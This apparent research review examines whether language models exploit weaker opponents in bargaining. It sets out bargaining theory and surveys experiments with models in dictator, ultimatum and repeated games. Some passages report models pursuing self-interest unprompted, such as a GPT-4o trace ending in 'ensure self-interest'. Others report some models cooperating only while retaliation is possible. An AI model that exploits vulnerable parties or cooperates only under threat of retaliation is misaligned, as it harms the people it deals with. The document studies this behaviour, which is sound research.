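# Whether language models exploit opponents' difficulties in zero-sum bargaining, and how to measure it

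## Bargaining games and what counts as exploiting an opponent

Bargaining is any process in which parties who would all gain from an agreement try to settle its terms. Economists have written formal theories of it since the middle of the twentieth century, and experimenters have tested those theories by having paid volunteers divide small sums of money. In the last few years, researchers have begun to run bargaining experiments with language models. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues, and further training on conversations and tasks turns it into an assistant that can answer questions, write letters or bargain. The interest is partly scientific and partly practical, because people have started to let these programs buy and sell for them, and anyone who bargains with one has reason to ask what it will do if it learns that they are short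 of time or money.

The question is whether a model takes more from an opponent who is in trouble and, if so, whether the trouble is why. Answering this requires some bargaining theory, which economists have long used to work out how much a player can gain from an opponent's weak position.

A *language-model agent* is a model that works in a loop, reading a message or result and then replying or acting, until the task ends. Its *system prompt* is text that the developer puts before everything else, hidden from the other party, to set out the agent's identity, goals and knowledge. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model long since replaced by newer ones, bargained over the price of a single item. The seller's prompt first identified it as an agent who wants to sell an item to a buyer. An *objective instruction*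 then told it to be "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational" and to get "the highest possible price". Next, the prompt gave the seller's minimum acceptable price and stressed repeatedly that it was absolute, because in earlier trials the agents had compromised on the minimum or treated it as a target. Other experimenters add a *backstory*, a few sentences on who a party is and what situation they are in. All of this text can move the price, so one observed price is poor evidence about the model.

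### Three games

In the *dictator game*, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money between herself and a recipient. The recipient must accept the division, so strictly speaking there is no bargaining, and a dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, describe the game as a pure measure of prosociality, because the recipient cannot respond and the dictator therefore has no selfish reason to share.

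The *ultimatum game*, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, adds a veto. A proposer suggests a division, and a responder accepts or rejects it. Both receive the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. If both care only about money, the responder should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount the rules allow.

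The everyday case is *price bargaining* between a buyer and a seller, usually over several rounds of offers and counteroffers. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the example of a house sale. The least the seller will accept is £50,000, and the most the buyer will pay is £70,000. These limits are their *reservation prices*, and the £20,000 between them is the *surplus*, the gain they can divide if they agree. At a price of £60,000, each gains £10,000. At £65,000, the seller gains £15,000 and the buyer gains £5,000.

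Once the parties reach a deal, the game is zero-sum in the sense that their gains always add up to £20,000, so a pound more for one side is a pound less for the other. If the talks fail, the whole £20,000 is lost, so the parties share an interest in agreeing even while they fight over the terms. In one dialogue that Deng and colleagues print, the seller's limit was $1,000 and the buyer's was $1,100. The buyer offered $1,050, exactly halfway, and the seller countered with $1,200. The buyer then ended the conversation, and neither side got any of the $100 surplus. A harsh demand is therefore risky whenever the opponent can refuse. "Zero-sum bargaining" is shorthand for bargaining over a fixed surplus that both sides lose if the talks fail.

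### What an opponent's weakness is worth

Failed talks rarely leave people with literally nothing. The seller may find another buyer, the worker may have another job to go to. What a side gets if there is no agreement is its *fallback payoff*, and John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 shows how fallbacks shape a deal. Nash derived it from axioms about what a reasonable agreement looks like, but where money is all that counts it comes down to a simple recipe: each side first receives its fallback, and the two then share the remainder equally. Call the surplus S and the fallbacks d1 and d2. The remainder is S − d1 − d2, and the first side's fallback plus half of that remainder simplifies to

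(S + d1 − d2)/2

If S = 100 and both fallbacks are 20, the two sides split the remaining 60 equally and each gets 50. If the opponent's fallback drops to 0, the remainder is 80 and the first side gets 20 + 40 = 60. The first side gains half a unit for every unit of fallback the opponent loses.

In one of Muthoo's variations on the house sale, the housing market may pick up during the talks and destroy the deal, in which case the seller would make £3,000 elsewhere and the buyer £7,000. The seller would therefore reject any price below £53,000, and the buyer any price above £63,000. Splitting the £10,000 between those limits equally gives a price of £58,000. If only the seller had an alternative, the same formula would give £61,500, so the buyer would pay £3,500 more for the same house.

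This can happen even if the parties never use their fallbacks. Miklánek's lecture slides *Game Theory* present that as the main lesson of Nash's solution and include an exercise on wages. A worker who brings a firm €30 an hour could earn €10 elsewhere. The firm could instead hire someone who produces €15 and accepts €5, so its fallback is also €10. The Nash wage is €15, but it would be €10 for the same work if the worker didn't have the other job available.

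Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 replaces the axioms with a procedure. Two players take turns to propose a division, and delay costs them something. A *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1 measures patience: at δ = 0.9, a gain that arrives one round later is worth 90% of the same gain now. Whoever proposes has to offer the other player as much as that player could get by refusing and making the next proposal, less the cost of the wait. So let x be the share that player 1 gets when she proposes, and y the share that player 2 gets when he proposes. Then x = 1 − δ2y and y = 1 − δ1x, and solving the two equations gives

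x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

When both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 of the surplus, and the excess over half comes entirely from moving first. If the opponent's discount factor is 0.5 instead, she gets 0.909. If the impatient player moves first, he still gets only 0.182. In the house example, a seller with δ = 0.9 who moves first would get £60,526 from an equally patient buyer and £68,182 from the impatient one. Muthoo, who avoids formulas, puts the price at £69,000 for a buyer who desperately needs a house. As both players approach perfect patience, the first-move advantage disappears and the split approaches the Nash bargaining solution. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* present this result alongside the theorem.

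Deng and colleagues inferred their agents' discount factor, δ, instead of assigning one. They measured the seller's share of the surplus and used Rubinstein's formula to find the δ that would produce it. When both agents were told to be patient and each knew the other's limit, the seller took about 63% of the surplus, which implies a δ of about 0.59. When the prompts described both agents as busy and ready to settle for a slightly worse price, the seller's share rose to about 78% and the implied δ fell to about 0.28. This is roughly the pattern Rubinstein's model predicts. Because both agents became impatient together, the test doesn't show how a patient seller treats a buyer it knows is in a hurry.

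Losing a fallback does not always weaken a bargainer. Muthoo distinguishes a breakdown caused by outside events, such as a change in the market, from an alternative that a party can choose by walking away. Suppose the seller, who would otherwise get £60,000, also has a fixed offer of £59,000 from somebody else. The buyer can ignore her threat to leave, because leaving would cost her £1,000. A rival offer of £62,000 would raise the price to about £62,000 but no higher. Muthoo calls this the *outside option principle*. The principle implies that reducing the fallback from 20 to 0 in the example with S = 100 has no effect, since two equally patient players would settle on 50 each anyway.

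In the ultimatum game, on the other hand, the proposer captures the full loss. A responder with a fallback of 20 accepts 20 and nothing lower; take the fallback away and, in theory, he accepts next to nothing. With a surplus of 100 and a fallback of 20 for the first side, the predictions for the same misfortune come out like this:

| Game, with players who care only about money | First side's share when the opponent's fallback is 20 | When it is 0 |
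|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum game | 80 | nearly 100 |
| Nash solution | 50 | 60 |
| Alternating offers, very patient players who can walk away | 50 | 50 |

An experimenter can therefore conclude little from seeing a model ignore an opponent's lost fallback without knowing which game the model was playing, because ignoring the loss is correct play in the game in the last row.

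### Harsh offers, exploitation and two kinds of difficulty

Standard theory often predicts that a competent bargainer takes more from a weaker opponent. Muthoo uses the word "exploit" in this descriptive sense. Someone who has been out of work for a long time may accept almost any wage, and employers can exploit that impatience and may end up with most of the gains from the job. In his account, poverty also weakens bargainers by making them impatient. If exploitation is to mean more than playing well, it needs a benchmark for what counts as taking more and a moral premise that explains why taking more is wrong.

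Harshness and exploitation are separate measurements that are easy to confuse. A *harsh offer* leaves the opponent much less than a stated benchmark. The benchmark has to be stated because possible benchmarks differ. For example, leaving 40 out of 100 to an opponent without a fallback is less than an equal split, but it matches Nash's solution in the example above. *Exploitation* is how much more a side demands when the opponent is in difficulty than it demands in the same game without the difficulty. A seller who asks every buyer for 90% of the surplus makes harsh offers but exploits nobody in this sense. If a seller asks comfortable buyers for 40% and desperate ones for 50%, her exploitation is 10 percentage points, even though she never asks for more than an equal split. A study that reports only the average offer can't show whether a seller demands more from buyers in difficulty.

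Whether a measured difference of ten points is wrong depends on a moral premise that the measurement can't supply. A person might hold that nobody should profit from distress they did nothing to relieve, which would make the ten points objectionable however generous the final terms. Someone else might answer that the desperate buyer is still better off with the deal than without it, and that an agent that declines to press an advantage is being generous with its client's money. Bargaining theory implies neither position and the measurement is consistent with both, so it seems best to call the difference "exploitation" and argue separately about whether it is wrong.

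An opponent's difficulty is *payoff-relevant* if it changes their fallback or patience, as when a buyer's lease ends on Friday or a seller's only other customer has gone bankrupt. It is *payoff-irrelevant* if it changes neither, as with a bereavement that leaves the buyer's limit, alternatives and deadline the same. A bargainer who cares only about money may have good reason to respond to the first kind but has none to respond to the second. If a seller lowers the price after hearing about a buyer's bereavement, the most natural explanation is sympathy, or at least an imitation of it. A price increase is harder to explain, because neither sympathy nor financial interest gives the seller a reason for it.

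In practice, it is hard to separate an opponent's personal difficulties from their bargaining position. A seller who hears that the buyer has just lost a parent may infer that the buyer is tired and impatient to finish. Unless the experimenter states each side's limits and how much each side loses by delaying, a story about hardship can also reveal information about payoffs. The dictator game can't test the strategic use of weakness, because the recipient has no veto. A selfish dictator already keeps everything and has nothing to gain from the recipient's troubles. The recipient's need can change what a dictator gives, but it must do so for some reason other than leverage.

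### What people do

People do not play these games as selfishly as predicted. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found that dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average and that 64% gave something. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, describes a reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann that found Engel's results robust with one important exception. They found that letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it had a significant effect, whereas Engel had not. The choices available can therefore affect the result, and a game in which the worst a player can do is give nothing may make players look more generous than they are.

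*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004), the standard reference on the ultimatum game, is a meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the total on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected offers less often when the offered share or the total was larger, and proposers offered a smaller share of larger totals.

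We cannot attribute the increase from 28% to 40% to kindness alone, because a proposer risks being refused. Suppose responders would refuse an offer of 20 out of 100 50% of the time and an offer of 40 5% of the time. The proposer would earn 40 on average from the first offer and 57 from the second. Even a purely selfish proposer who knew this would offer 40, which looks fair. So a generous-looking ultimatum offer is weak evidence of generosity, and a very low one may simply be bad play against people.

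A recipient's need raises giving, at least in the dictator game. Izzidien and Stillwell (2021), in *Using Word Embeddings Based on Psychological Studies of Fairness...*, review this literature and report that, age aside, need and legitimacy (roughly, whether somebody has earned or deserves the money) had the strongest positive effects in Engel's data, which covered 20,813 trials. In one experiment they describe, selfish behaviour almost vanished when the instructions included the sentence "Note that he relies on you", which had no bearing on anyone's payoffs. But they also cite evidence that people do not share more of the money they have earned with those in greater need. And when dictators could hand the decision to an agent, they generally preferred to, and the amounts shared fell sharply.

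Personal details seem to matter less when the other side can reject the offer. When Charness and Gneezy (2006) revealed players' family names, average dictator gifts rose from 18% to 27%, but there was no effect in ultimatum games. One experiment with surnames is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason not to assume that a backstory will affect a negotiation the same way it affects a one-sided gift.

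So people in the dictator game tend to give more to someone in need, which is the opposite of exploitation. These averages don't show whether people would do the same when the need weakens an opponent who can refuse, and the stronger side stands to profit from that weakness.

People also judge a model that bargains for someone at least as strictly as they judge a person. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate the appropriateness of eleven ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game, where the split was chosen by either a person or a language model to which a person had delegated the choice. Raters found the model's offers less appropriate overall, although the most common answers were the same for both. In a further experiment on the ultimatum game, participants thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a human. The researchers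 had suggested beforehand that people might see a low offer from a machine as attempted exploitation. The ratings are consistent with this idea but do not establish it, because a rating of appropriateness does not show what motive the rater had in mind.

### Why a harsh offer is ambiguous

Suppose a developer instructs a model to maximise profit, and it makes a harsh offer to a buyer in trouble. The offer might be a *strategic choice*, meaning that the model adjusts its offers to the opponent's position as the goal requires, without being told to. The model might instead be obeying a prompt that asked for aggression, in which case it would have been just as harsh to a buyer with three other sellers waiting. Or it may be reproducing the way haggling usually goes in its training text, where sellers start high. In the dialogues of Deng and colleagues, a seller instructed to be aggressive and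 get the highest possible price repeatedly opened at $2,000 with a buyer whose limit was $1,100. The opening was harsh, but it cannot have been a response to the buyer's position, because the basic prompt gave the seller no information about the buyer's limit. A kind offer after an instruction to be kind is ambiguous in the same way. One offer under one prompt fits all of these explanations, and only a design that varies the opponent's position while holding the instruction fixed can begin to separate them.

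## What models offer in single-offer games

In the simplest bargaining experiments, a researcher asks a model to divide a sum with another player, without supplying a persona, hardship story or goal. This report uses the answers mostly as a baseline for measuring exploitation.

In an early study, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had GPT models from 2022 predict whether a named responder, such as Ms. Huang, would accept an offer out of $10. The largest model roughly reproduced human behaviour. Its simulated responders nearly always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing. The smaller models' acceptance rates barely changed with the offer.

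### Giving with and without reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models choose for themselves rather than predict what Ms. Huang would do. In the dictator game, they told each model that it had 100 points and its partner had 0, that it would keep whatever it did not give away, and that everything else, including the best strategy and any future dealings, was uncertain. The model then had to name a number of points to give, from 0 to 100. Each model answered 100 times.

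They tested four pairs of models. In each pair, one model answers directly and the other is a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Anthropic's pair gives the cleanest comparison because both members are the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its "extended thinking" mode off or on.

Two other games measured cooperation. In this version of the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double. In the *public goods game*, each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pool that is doubled and split equally, so a contributor gets back only 50 points from the 100 she puts in. In both games a selfish player keeps everything, although everyone would do better if all gave than if all kept.

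| Models (direct / reasoning) | Dictator game: average points given, out of 100 | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperative choices in 100 trials | Public goods game: cooperative choices in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 49.6 / 42.0 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47.3 / 29.7 | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 48.8 / 27.6 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 41.0 / 32.1 | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

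The reasoning version gave less in every pair, but o1 and DeepSeek-R1 differed in how they gave less. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99 of its 100 trials. The o1 model gave nothing in 16% of trials, so for its overall average to be 42, it must have averaged 50 in the other 84%. The standard deviation that Li and Shirado report, 18.3 points, is exactly what a mixture of 84 equal splits and 16 zeros would produce, so o1 almost certainly gave half most of the time and nothing the rest of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently much less generous, giving about 28 points with a standard deviation of only 4. Engel found the same average for human dictators.

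Comparing GPT-4o with o1 can't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the two models may differ in other ways. Li and Shirado came closer in a separate experiment that used only GPT-4o and made it write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. It cooperated 96% of the time with no extra steps and 33% with fifteen. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. In one of the five-step trials they describe, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The prompt had never told the model to pursue its own interest, so at least in that trial, the selfish goal came from the model's own reasoning. This matters for anyone trying to infer a model's motives from its response to an instruction.

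Li and Shirado suggest, as a possible high-level explanation, that training on human feedback rewards cooperative answers, while reasoning techniques were partly influenced by programs built to win at poker, a zero-sum game. The experiments don't test this explanation.

The ultimatum game in their study tests responders only. The model names the lowest offer it would accept, and the study treats a higher minimum as greater willingness to punish a stingy partner. GPT-4o's minimum averaged 10 points and o1's averaged 7, a difference that falls short of conventional statistical significance. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 9 and its thinking version 8. But DeepSeek's minimum rose from 10 points without reasoning to 22 with it, and Claude's also rose. Models that give away nearly half when they hold all the power will thus accept about a tenth when they hold little.

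In the other two punishment games, the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had behaved badly. When that player had failed to return the model's own generosity, the reasoning models punished less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. Out of 100 trials, o1 punished in 4 and GPT-4o in 13, Google's thinking version in 74 and its standard version in 100, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 and DeepSeek-V3 in 90. When the player had taken points from a third player, o1 punished in 59 trials and GPT-4o in 98, and Google's thinking version in 81 and its standard version in 100, but DeepSeek-R1 punished every time and DeepSeek-V3 95 times. Reasoning lowers giving fairly reliably in these models, but its effect on punishment depends on the model and the game.

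### Does the risk of rejection change the offer?

The difference between a proposer's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games is more informative than either offer alone. A proposer who offers more in the ultimatum game, where the other side can refuse, is responding to the risk of rejection, while one who offers the same amount in both games is probably applying a rule, such as "split it equally".

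*Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) reports that human responders reject an offer of 10% about nine times in ten and typically accept 40% to 50%. With 100 points to divide, a selfish proposer facing such responders would give 0 in the dictator game and about 40 in the ultimatum game, a gap of 40 points. A proposer who always splits equally has a gap of zero. People give an average of 28 in the dictator game and 40 in the ultimatum game, a gap of 12. Roughly, people would have given 28 of those 40 points anyway and add 12 because the responder can say no. These averages come from different volunteers, so the difference is only a rough guide to what any one person does.

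Individual offers also suggest that people have mixed motives. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) describes a four-country experiment in which the most common offer was the one that earned the proposer the most, given how often responders refused. It also cites a later study in which 60% of proposers offered more than the earnings-maximizing amount.

Few studies report a model's offers in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game, partly because researchers often use the ultimatum game to study responders. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) uses models as proposers in the dictator game and as responders in the ultimatum game, as Li and Shirado do.

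*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) has the broadest recent data. It covers 38 games, including the ultimatum and dictator games, and 25 models from seven developers, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. Affonso does not report average dictator offers, though anyone should be able to calculate them from the public dataset. The 32 points that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave as a dictator with thinking on are a poor substitute. Subtracting them from the ultimatum offers leaves 8 to 18 points, but this is very weak evidence of how much Claude adds for fear of rejection, because the models and prompts differ. Most of Affonso's games also lasted ten rounds, so a proposer could worry about the next round too.

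Affonso also ran the *Nash demand game*, in which two players name their shares simultaneously and both get nothing if the demands total more than 100. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%. Such low demands reflect caution at least as much as generosity, because points that neither player claims go to nobody. Two models making demands in this range would waste 18 to 36 of the 100 points.

Affonso's repeated games partly substitute for the missing comparison between ultimatum and dictator offers. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, other players can retaliate against a defection in round nine but not against one in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to under 2%, while Claude Opus 4.6's went from 56% to 57%. Gemini and GPT-4.1 seem to cooperate while the other side can retaliate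 and stop once it can't. A large gap between ultimatum and dictator offers would indicate the same kind of sensitivity, which Opus 4.6 does not show here. However, these are not bargaining games, and Affonso ran the most capable models only once against each opponent in each game. He also found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict how much a model demanded in bargaining, so Gemini's drop in cooperation is not evidence that it would be the harsher negotiator.

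A smaller model provides evidence for the equal-split rule. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for internal features that drive altruistic choices. It found that Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4% in the dictator game under a neutral prompt. The same model sent only 16.4% in a trust game, where the money grows on its way to the recipient and the recipient may send some back. If the model were acting on a general concern for the other player, it would be unlikely to give less in the game where a gift does more good. A habit of answering "half" whenever the question is how to divide something explains both results better, although the risk of getting nothing back may also have reduced what the model sent in the trust game. Zhang and colleagues also ran the ultimatum game, but they plot the distribution of baseline offers without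 giving an average to compare with the 46.4%.

Even a complete set of paired figures would not show whether every model offers strategically. A model that gives 50 as a dictator has no reason to offer more in the ultimatum game, since responders already accept 50. The gap between its two offers would be zero whether or not it had considered the risk of rejection. The comparison can reveal strategy only in models that give well under half as dictators, and among those Li and Shirado tested, these are mostly the reasoning versions.

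### Which offers people count as harsh

DeepSeek-R1's 28 points are more than a purely selfish player would give, similar to what human dictators give, and well below an equal split. Niszczota and Antoniou provide some evidence on which of these benchmarks people apply when a model decides on somebody's behalf. Their raters earned a bonus for guessing the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people believe others consider appropriate. They rated the equal split as the most appropriate choice whether a model or a person was dividing the money. For gifts of £4 and £5 out of £10, they rated models about 0.2 lower than people on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference shrank as the gifts grew, and from £8 upwards it was not significant.

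In the ultimatum game, the 1,505 Americans who rated rejections approved more of rejecting a machine's offer than a person's, but the difference was statistically clear only for offers of six or more out of ten. If people saw stingy offers from machines as a special kind of exploitation, the difference should have appeared for low offers. Responders may not act according to what they consider proper, however, and Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment in which people raised their minimum acceptable offer when a language model was proposing. A selfish client whose model faces such people has a reason to let it offer slightly more.

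They also set out a simple formula for the pull of a norm, in which a player's satisfaction is her payoff minus γ times the square of her shortfall from the norm. For a dictator with 100 points and a norm of 50, giving c points is worth

(100 − c) − γ(50 − c)²

and the best gift is 50 − 1/(2γ), or nothing if that is negative. The human average of 28 corresponds to a γ of about 0.023. To give exactly 50 when 49 is available, a dictator needs a γ above 1, more than forty times as large. GPT-4o behaves as if it had such a γ in 99 trials out of 100. No single value fits o1, which in most trials acts as if γ were above 1 and in the rest as if it were 0.01 or less. Switching between two stock answers describes o1 better than any stable weighing of fairness against points.

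### Limits of short prompts

All of these results depend on a few lines of prompt text. Li and Shirado ask the model how many points it will "give to your partner", and mention that the partner has none. In its dictator game, *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for behavioural science, asks how the model would like to "divide the money" with "another player". The incentives are the same, but a partner with nothing sounds needier than another player, so a model may not give the same answer to both prompts.

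Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested this directly. They wrote many versions of seven games, including the dictator and ultimatum games, changing the description but not the payoffs. They then fitted a simple predictive model to a language model's choices in some versions, using only the payoffs, and tested it on a version it had not seen. If only payoffs mattered, it would do as well there as a predictive model fitted to that version, but it often did worse. DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the other models tested, and asking models to reason step by step helped on average, though not in every case. A figure such as 49.6 therefore describes GPT-4o under one wording, not a fixed trait. Deliberate changes to the prompt are another source of variation. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned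 Behaviors* (2025), for example, has greedy and selfless characters play the ultimatum game.

The games are also famous, and Aher and colleagues concede that their models had almost certainly trained on descriptions of the experiments they were simulating. Later models have had more such papers to learn from. In *BehaviorBench*, the system prompt even identifies the model as a player in an economics game. A model could offer 40 in the ultimatum game because it worked out the risk of rejection or because it had read that people offer 40, and we can't tell which from the offer alone.

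Human volunteers in these experiments are usually paid what they keep, while a model's points are worth nothing to it or to anyone else. A model that gives away half of 100 imaginary points may behave differently when the money belongs to a client who has asked for a good price.

The bunching of offers at 50 is the biggest problem for measuring exploitation. A model that already gives everyone half can offer more to someone in need only by taking the smaller share itself, so a hardship story may appear to have no effect even on a model that responds to hardship. DeepSeek-R1 would be a better starting point because it gives about 28 points with little variation, so its offers could move clearly in either direction.

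## Instructions to be greedy, fair or sympathetic

The quickest way to move a model off the equal split is to assign it a personality. An experimenter can write "you are greedy" in the prompt, describe the model as sad, or retell the game as a story about two old allies, all without changing any payoffs. Models respond to all of these changes, sometimes very strongly, but it is less clear whether their responses show anything beyond role-play.

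### Greedy, fair and selfless proposers

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, by Neemesh Yadav and colleagues, uses a longer version of the ultimatum game. Two agents running on the same model have $10 to divide. The proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, the proposer offers another, for up to five rounds. If they reach no deal, both get nothing. Neither side loses money by waiting, and the responder never makes an offer. Two players who cared only about money would therefore reach the same result as in the ordinary ultimatum game, with the proposer getting nearly everything.

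Each agent's prompt defines three characters and assigns it one. A greedy person "is selfish and only cares about themselves", a fair person is willing to share equally, and a selfless person is willing to give everything to others. The agents also reasoned in one of five ways before acting: answering directly, thinking step by step, or first answering questions about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, about the other player's, or about both. (Psychologists call the ability to reason about mental states *theory of mind*.) Each model played ten games for every combination of nine character pairings and five ways of reasoning, or 450 games. The six models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, played 2,700 games in total.

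Yadav and colleagues scored the agents against targets. A greedy proposer should open by asking for at least $7 of the $10, a fair one for $5, and a selfless one for at most $3. A greedy responder should accept no less than $6, a fair one $5, and a selfless one at most $4. They drew on human experiments to set these figures, but researchers have seldom studied truly selfless players, so the selfless targets mirror the greedy ones.

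The agents picked a strategy label for each offer from a list, and they mostly picked one that matched their character. For their opening offers, greedy proposers picked a greedy label in 896 of 899 games, and fair proposers picked a fair one in 848 of 900. In the paper as first published, Yadav and colleagues claimed that greedy proposers came closer to human norms when they did not choose a greedy strategy. They withdrew that claim in October 2026, after finding that their code had made comparisons with combinations of character and strategy that never occurred.

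The final divisions were milder than the labels suggest. Greedy proposers ended with 60% to 64% of the money on average, which Yadav and colleagues count as falling short of the 70% target. They suggest that training models to be cooperative makes them less greedy. A simpler explanation is that the proposers opened greedily and lost ground when responders refused. The 70% target applies to opening offers, and nearly all the greedy openings met it. In the corrected analysis, the three greedy proposers that opened with a fair offer ended about $2 further from the target than the others did, which is the full distance from an even split to $7. (In a separate regression in the paper, greedy openings end 62 cents further off target than fair ones, which is hard to reconcile with this.) A proposer that asks for $8, is refused three times and takes $6 in round four ends below 70% even though it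 was about as greedy as its opponent allowed.

Many selfless proposers, by contrast, did not follow their instructions in the first offer. They picked a generous label in only 740 of 899 games (82%). One likely cause is that every proposer's prompt also contains the line "Your goal is to maximize your share of the money." In one transcript, a selfless proposer running on Llama-3.1-8B sets out to maximise its share "as a selfless person", works out a split of $5 each, and then proposes $8 for itself and $2 for the other player. A selfless agent that keeps half may just be compromising between the two instructions, so its offer is poor evidence that training has made the model resist extreme generosity.

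The responder's prompt has no such line. Even so, when a selfless GPT-4o responder was offered the full $10, it wrote that the rules of the game required it to maximise its share, and accepted. Similarly, in Li and Shirado's GPT-4o trial, the model's reasoning ended by appealing to self-interest, though nobody had asked it to.

The reasoning method mattered much less than the assigned character. Answering questions about the other player brought opening offers 16 cents closer to the target than thinking step by step did. That effect remained significant, though more weakly, when Yadav and colleagues accounted for the similarity of games within each condition, but the other seven significant effects of reasoning did not. All the effects of the proposer's character remained significant.

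Three of the researchers also read 162 samples of the agents' reasoning. They agreed fairly well on whether an offer or decision followed from the reasoning, but poorly on whether the reasoning fitted the assigned character. Such poor agreement among people who know the game makes the reasoning weak evidence of a motive.

### The same characters in newer models

Yadav and colleagues later repeated the greedy and selfless conditions with four newer models, again with ten games per condition. GPT-5.2's greedy proposers averaged only 47% to 48% of the money against greedy responders. For the other three models, the table gives the proposer's percentage of the money in games that ended in a deal, calculated from the total payouts. The first figure in each cell is for agents that answered directly, and the second is for agents that first answered questions about both players.

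| Proposer and responder | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, fair | 50 / 51 | 50 / 50 | 74 / 56 |
| Greedy, greedy | 50 / 49 | 50 / 50 | 83 / 66 |
| Greedy, selfless | 85 / 55 | 90 / 89 | 67 / 78 |
| Selfless, fair | 17 / 36 | 0 / 30 | 60 / 28 |
| Selfless, greedy | 0 / 22 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 33 |
| Selfless, selfless | 54 / 50 | 0 / 43 | 18 / 12 |

When told to be greedy, Claude may have followed the same plan against every opponent, starting by asking for about $9 and lowering its demand by a dollar each round. The paper describes Claude as proposing an even split to the fair and greedy responders, but its other figures suggest that the even splits came only at the end. Those games lasted 4.9 to 5 rounds, the opening offers all met the greedy target, and the rejected offers would have left responders about $2.50 on average. The plan fits these figures,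 since it offers $1, $2, $3 and $4, which average $2.50, and then $5 at the deadline. Selfless responders accepted Claude's first demand of about $9. Claude could therefore appear fair to some opponents and ruthless to selfless ones without judging them, and its prompt did not reveal the responder's character.

When it answered directly, selfless Claude offered the entire $10 every time, which is more than its target required. Greedy responders accepted immediately. Fair responders usually held out until near the deadline, and selfless ones rejected the offer four times before accepting in round five. So even when a selfless proposer follows its instructions fully, the outcome can look like a bargaining failure for several rounds.

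When instructed to be selfless, Claude and Gemini were less generous if they first answered questions about both players. Gemini's selfless openings exceeded the $3 ceiling by at most 30 cents when it answered directly, and by $1.10 to $1.90 when it answered the questions first. Reasoning also reduced giving in Li and Shirado's dictator games, but these results only hint at the same effect, because there were ten games per condition and the prompt included an instruction to maximise one's share.

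GPT-5.4 nano showed the opposite pattern, with a strange result in one condition. When it answered directly as a selfless proposer facing a greedy responder, it reached a deal in only three games out of ten and kept all $10 in each. Yadav and colleagues see the low rate of agreement as another kind of breakdown in a small model, but their averages suggest a more specific explanation. The seven failed games account for 35 of the 38 rounds, so the three deals took one round each, which means the proposer asked for everything and the responder immediately agreed to get nothing. In the other seven games, the proposer opened generously, and the responder kept rejecting offers that nearly always gave it $6 or more. Offers took the form "I get $X and you get $Y", and a responder that took "I" to mean itself would accept the offers that gave it nothing and reject the generous ones. If so, the result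 comes from misreading the offers and has little to do with greed or selflessness.

### Agreeable and disagreeable bargainers

In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, personalities based on the Big Five traits that psychologists use to describe character (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each of ten agents was high or low in one trait, and its prompt listed phrases to match. Every agent played every other agent, and a copy of itself, in both seats. Noh and Chang ran each of the 100 pairings ten times with one issue and five times with several, for a total of 1,500 games.

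In the single-issue game, the agents took turns proposing how to divide $100, for up to six rounds. The second player made the last offer, so if both cared only about money, the first player would end up with $1. In the multi-issue game, they divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One player valued a crepe at $3 and an apple at $1, and the other valued them the other way round. Both valued a banana at $2. Halving everything would give each player $30. If each took all of their favourite item and half the bananas, each would get $40, so this game is not zero-sum.

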